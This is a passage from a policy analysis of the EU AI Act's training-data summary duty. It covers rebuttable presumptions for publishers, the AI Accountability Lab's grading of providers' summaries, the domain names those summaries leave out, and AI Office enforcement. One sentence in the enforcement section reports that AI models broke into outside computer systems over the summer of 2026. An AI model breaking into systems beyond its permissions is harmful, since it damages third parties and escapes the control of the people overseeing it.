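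A more serious difficulty is deciding what makes use "plausible". Most large language models train on vast amounts of web text, so any given model has plausibly been trained on almost any freely accessible news site. If a court accepted that as enough, nearly every publisher could bring a claim against nearly every provider, and providers might settle weak claims because fighting them would cost more. Requiring passages of matching text would avoid this, but the presumption would then do little for publishers whose articles were used in training but never reproduced in a model's output.

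An honest provider could also struggle to rebut the presumption. A company with complete records can search them for an exact copy of an article but may miss an altered one, so finding no match does not prove that the article was absent. A company that built its chatbot on someone else's model may never have had the training data.

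## What AI companies have published and how the duty is enforced

For at least the first seven months of the duty, the best-known AI companies do not seem to have published any summaries. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI all released new models in the second half of 2025 with only a short passage about training data. OpenAI's passage for GPT-5 was one sentence long.

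Most of the evidence about published summaries comes from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which began this work with Mozilla. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries and found five documents, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The one for Microsoft's Phi-4 followed the template's structure, but Microsoft did not present it as a public summary. That month, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required, and Mistral did not reply.

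Companies published summaries once enforcement was close. By 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and thought that 20 more were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, the lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries as found and 46 as missing.

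These counts are rough. Microsoft alone accounts for 20 of the 80 summaries. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 missing ones, but it says its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family covers one of those models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The lab objects to family summaries because companies may train related models on different data. The count of 46 is probably too low, though, because it includes nothing from Alibaba or from Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi. In August the lab found only one Chinese company with a summary, MiniMax. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since published summaries.

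### How the lab grades a summary

Blankvoort and colleagues divided the template into 242 checks, 46 of them on scraped data. The checks range from whether the provider gives its name to whether an answer is clear or consistent. An assessor scores each check 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies the score by a weight, which is higher for important questions about data sources than for general ones. The checks on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness produce a transparency grade, and those on accessibility and comprehension produce a usefulness grade, both on a scale from A+ to F.

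| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The grades are not legal findings. The assessors count optional fields as required, to reward providers that fill them in, so a provider can lose marks for leaving out something it was allowed to omit. One person scores each summary and a second verifies the scores. The two recorded no disagreements over the first five documents, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than if the second person had scored them independently. The assessors can't see the training data, so they can't tell whether an answer is true.

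A summary can score highly for usefulness without being useful to a publisher. The AI Accountability Lab's score sheet *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic 100% for the usefulness of its section on private datasets, although Anthropic describes those datasets only as covering "diverse domains and content types". The overall scores are also hard to reproduce. According to the paper, they are averages of the section scores. For Claude Opus 5, a simple average would be 59% for usefulness (a C), but the lab reports 49% (a D+), presumably because some sections weigh more than others.

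The gap between the small open projects and the large companies is still too wide for the scoring method to explain. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, argue that if small teams can complete the template, well-funded companies can too. This is fair for most fields, but the small teams often had less to disclose. The developers of Apertus and SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, report no crawling of their own, no commercial licences and no user data, according to Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. They never had to list scraped domains, so their good grades don't show how hard that is, although a company that runs its own crawler at least knows which sites it has visited.

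### The missing domain names

The AI Accountability Lab's most important finding for publishers, reported in August 2026, was that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. News Media Europe had complained that a list of the top 10% of websites would leave out small publishers. Because providers did not publish even that list, large publishers could not find their names either.

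In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Google published its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family, and Anthropic published its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3 Pro family | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
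| Most relevant domains | Types of site, such as research repositories and "region-specific portals" | Websites in education, government, law and research | Types of site, and "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net" |
| Crawlers | GPTBot | A link to a list of Google's crawlers | ClaudeBot |
| Period of collection | About March 2013 to May 2026 | No period, only a knowledge cut-off of January 2025 | March 2024 to July 2026 |
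| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | None named | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Opt-outs | robots.txt rules for GPTBot | robots.txt and a control called Google-Extended | robots.txt rules, "where appropriate" |

None of the three summaries names a website in the domain field. OpenAI dated its summary 2 September, almost a month after the lab published its criticism. Some of the other summaries published since August may do better.

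The instructions for this field, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, call for a list of the most relevant domain names, though a provider might argue that a description is enough because the field's title uses the word "summary". Uncertainty over how to rank text against video doesn't justify leaving out the names either, because any ranking would produce them.

Protecting trade secrets is a possible motive. Open Future doubts there is much to protect, because it believes the big developers all train on roughly the same public web and would publish nearly identical lists. It suspects that they were buying time and did not want to make this obvious. That is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check whether the lists are so similar until at least two of them publish one.

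The other fields vary in how useful they are to publishers. A newspaper can search its server logs for OpenAI's GPTBot or Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Google links to a list of several crawlers and says it uses crawlers for its search indexes and other products, so a visit in the logs is weak evidence that Google used the site for training. Mistral had not named its crawlers when the AI Accountability Lab checked in August.

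OpenAI's collection period begins more than two years before the company existed, so someone else must have gathered some of the material. OpenAI does not explain this. The period also spans 13 years, which is too long to help a publisher work out when its content was copied.

OpenAI gives the most helpful answer on opt-outs. It says it takes steps to also apply robots.txt rules for GPTBot to public datasets, where it has those rules for the domains concerned. If it does this reliably, a newspaper that blocks GPTBot also keeps the copies of its articles in Common Crawl out of OpenAI's training data. Anthropic describes only how its own crawler behaves. None of the three companies mentions the TDM Reservation Protocol or notices in a website's terms and conditions, so a publisher that relied on either cannot tell from what they published whether they honoured it.

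OpenAI also gives more detail than the others on pirate sites. It uses the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets as a signal when deciding which sites to exclude. A publisher could check whether a site that copies its articles is on that list, though listed sites are not necessarily excluded.

None of the companies mentions news or press publications. Newspapers could be among OpenAI's "general-interest sites" or the "acquired physical texts" that Anthropic reports under other sources, but readers can't tell whether they are.

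### What the template hides and what companies leave out

Some of these gaps come from the Commission's template, which does not require companies to disclose individual articles, licensing partners or the domains inside Common Crawl. The template's size ranges have also become nearly useless for large models. Maynard found that Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, which is small enough to run on a laptop, both fall in the top range of more than 10 trillion tokens.

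The companies are responsible for the missing domain names and for the thin descriptions of private datasets. The template asks which languages those datasets contain and whether the material is under copyright. OpenAI writes of "a diverse set of domains and contexts", and Google lists educational materials, scientific reasoning and mathematics, but neither answers the question about copyright. The template also asks whether the company has commercial licences with rightsholders. Anthropic answers yes, while OpenAI answers "Other" and describes "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives.

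The AI Accountability Lab criticises providers for not saying which version of Common Crawl they used. Common Crawl publishes a new collection every month or two, so without the version a publisher does not know which collections to search. Google names no public dataset. This would be correct if none passed the 3% threshold for naming a dataset, but Google does not say that none did.

Some summaries were also late or hard to find. The summary for Gemini 3 Pro was due in November 2025, when Google put the model on the EU market, but its first version is dated July 2026. The lab found several summaries only by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with the model's documentation. A publisher that wants to check every provider would have to do the same searching.

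### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has had the power to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrections (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). It can also impose fines and restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office will not check whether a provider lawfully used a particular article. Legislators set this limit in Recital 108 of the AI Act, under which the AI Office should monitor whether providers have published a summary and adopted a copyright policy, without a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data. A publisher with a complaint about its own articles therefore has to go to court. But the limit doesn't protect a provider that has left out its domain list, because an official can see the omission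 by reading the form.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. The requests went to dozens of companies, Boursorama reported in *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). A large part of them concerned safety, because AI models had broken into outside computer systems over the summer. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the requests also covered copyright compliance, but she did not name the companies.

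At least some of the requests probably concern the summaries. The most specific account, a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web titled *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), describes two sets of requests to more than thirty providers, one on safety and one on copyright and transparency. The second was aimed especially at companies that had not published summaries or had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office. A blog is weak evidence on its own, but the AI Accountability Lab also says, citing Euractiv, that the AI Office is investigating compliance with the duty to publish summaries. Neither account makes clear whether the AI Office is also pursuing companies that published summaries without domain names, which matters more to publishers than how many letters it sent.

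No fine over a summary appears to have become public by early December 2026. In late November, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents rather than summaries. Four months is a short time for an EU investigation, and draft procedural rules would give the Commission much longer. Any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*.

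Publishers may be able to help speed up enforcement. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a separate channel for whistleblowers. If a newspaper finds GPTBot in its logs but OpenAI's summary has no domain list, it could report the missing list without having to prove anything about its articles.

### Whether the Commission has revised the template

The European Commission does not appear to have changed the template. In late August 2026, its download page, *Avis explicatif et modèle pour le résumé public du contenu* (2025), still offered the July 2025 version.

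Blankvoort and colleagues suggest more structured questions, a guide to what each field should contain, and testing the fields with their intended users. They also propose a central portal for all summaries, so that publishers would not have to search for them. Structured questions would probably help most with domains, because a field that accepts only a file of domain names would be much harder to fill with a sentence about "region-specific portals". These changes would make evasion harder but would not require providers to disclose anything new, so they would not satisfy News Media Europe.

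The association demanded itemised disclosure in June 2026, before any of the three summaries described here appeared. Other publishers have since put more emphasis on enforcement. At the Frankfurt Book Fair in October, Elizabeth Crossick of RELX, which publishes scientific journals, called many of the Act's requirements "very weak" and said that AI companies have little incentive to comply without consequences. *Frankfurter Buchmesse 2026* (Dupuy, 2026) also reports on the Frankfurt Appeal, in which publishers ask policymakers to make existing rules effective before adding new ones. Making the existing rules effective could bring quick results for a national newspaper, but not for a local weekly that falls below the cutoff.
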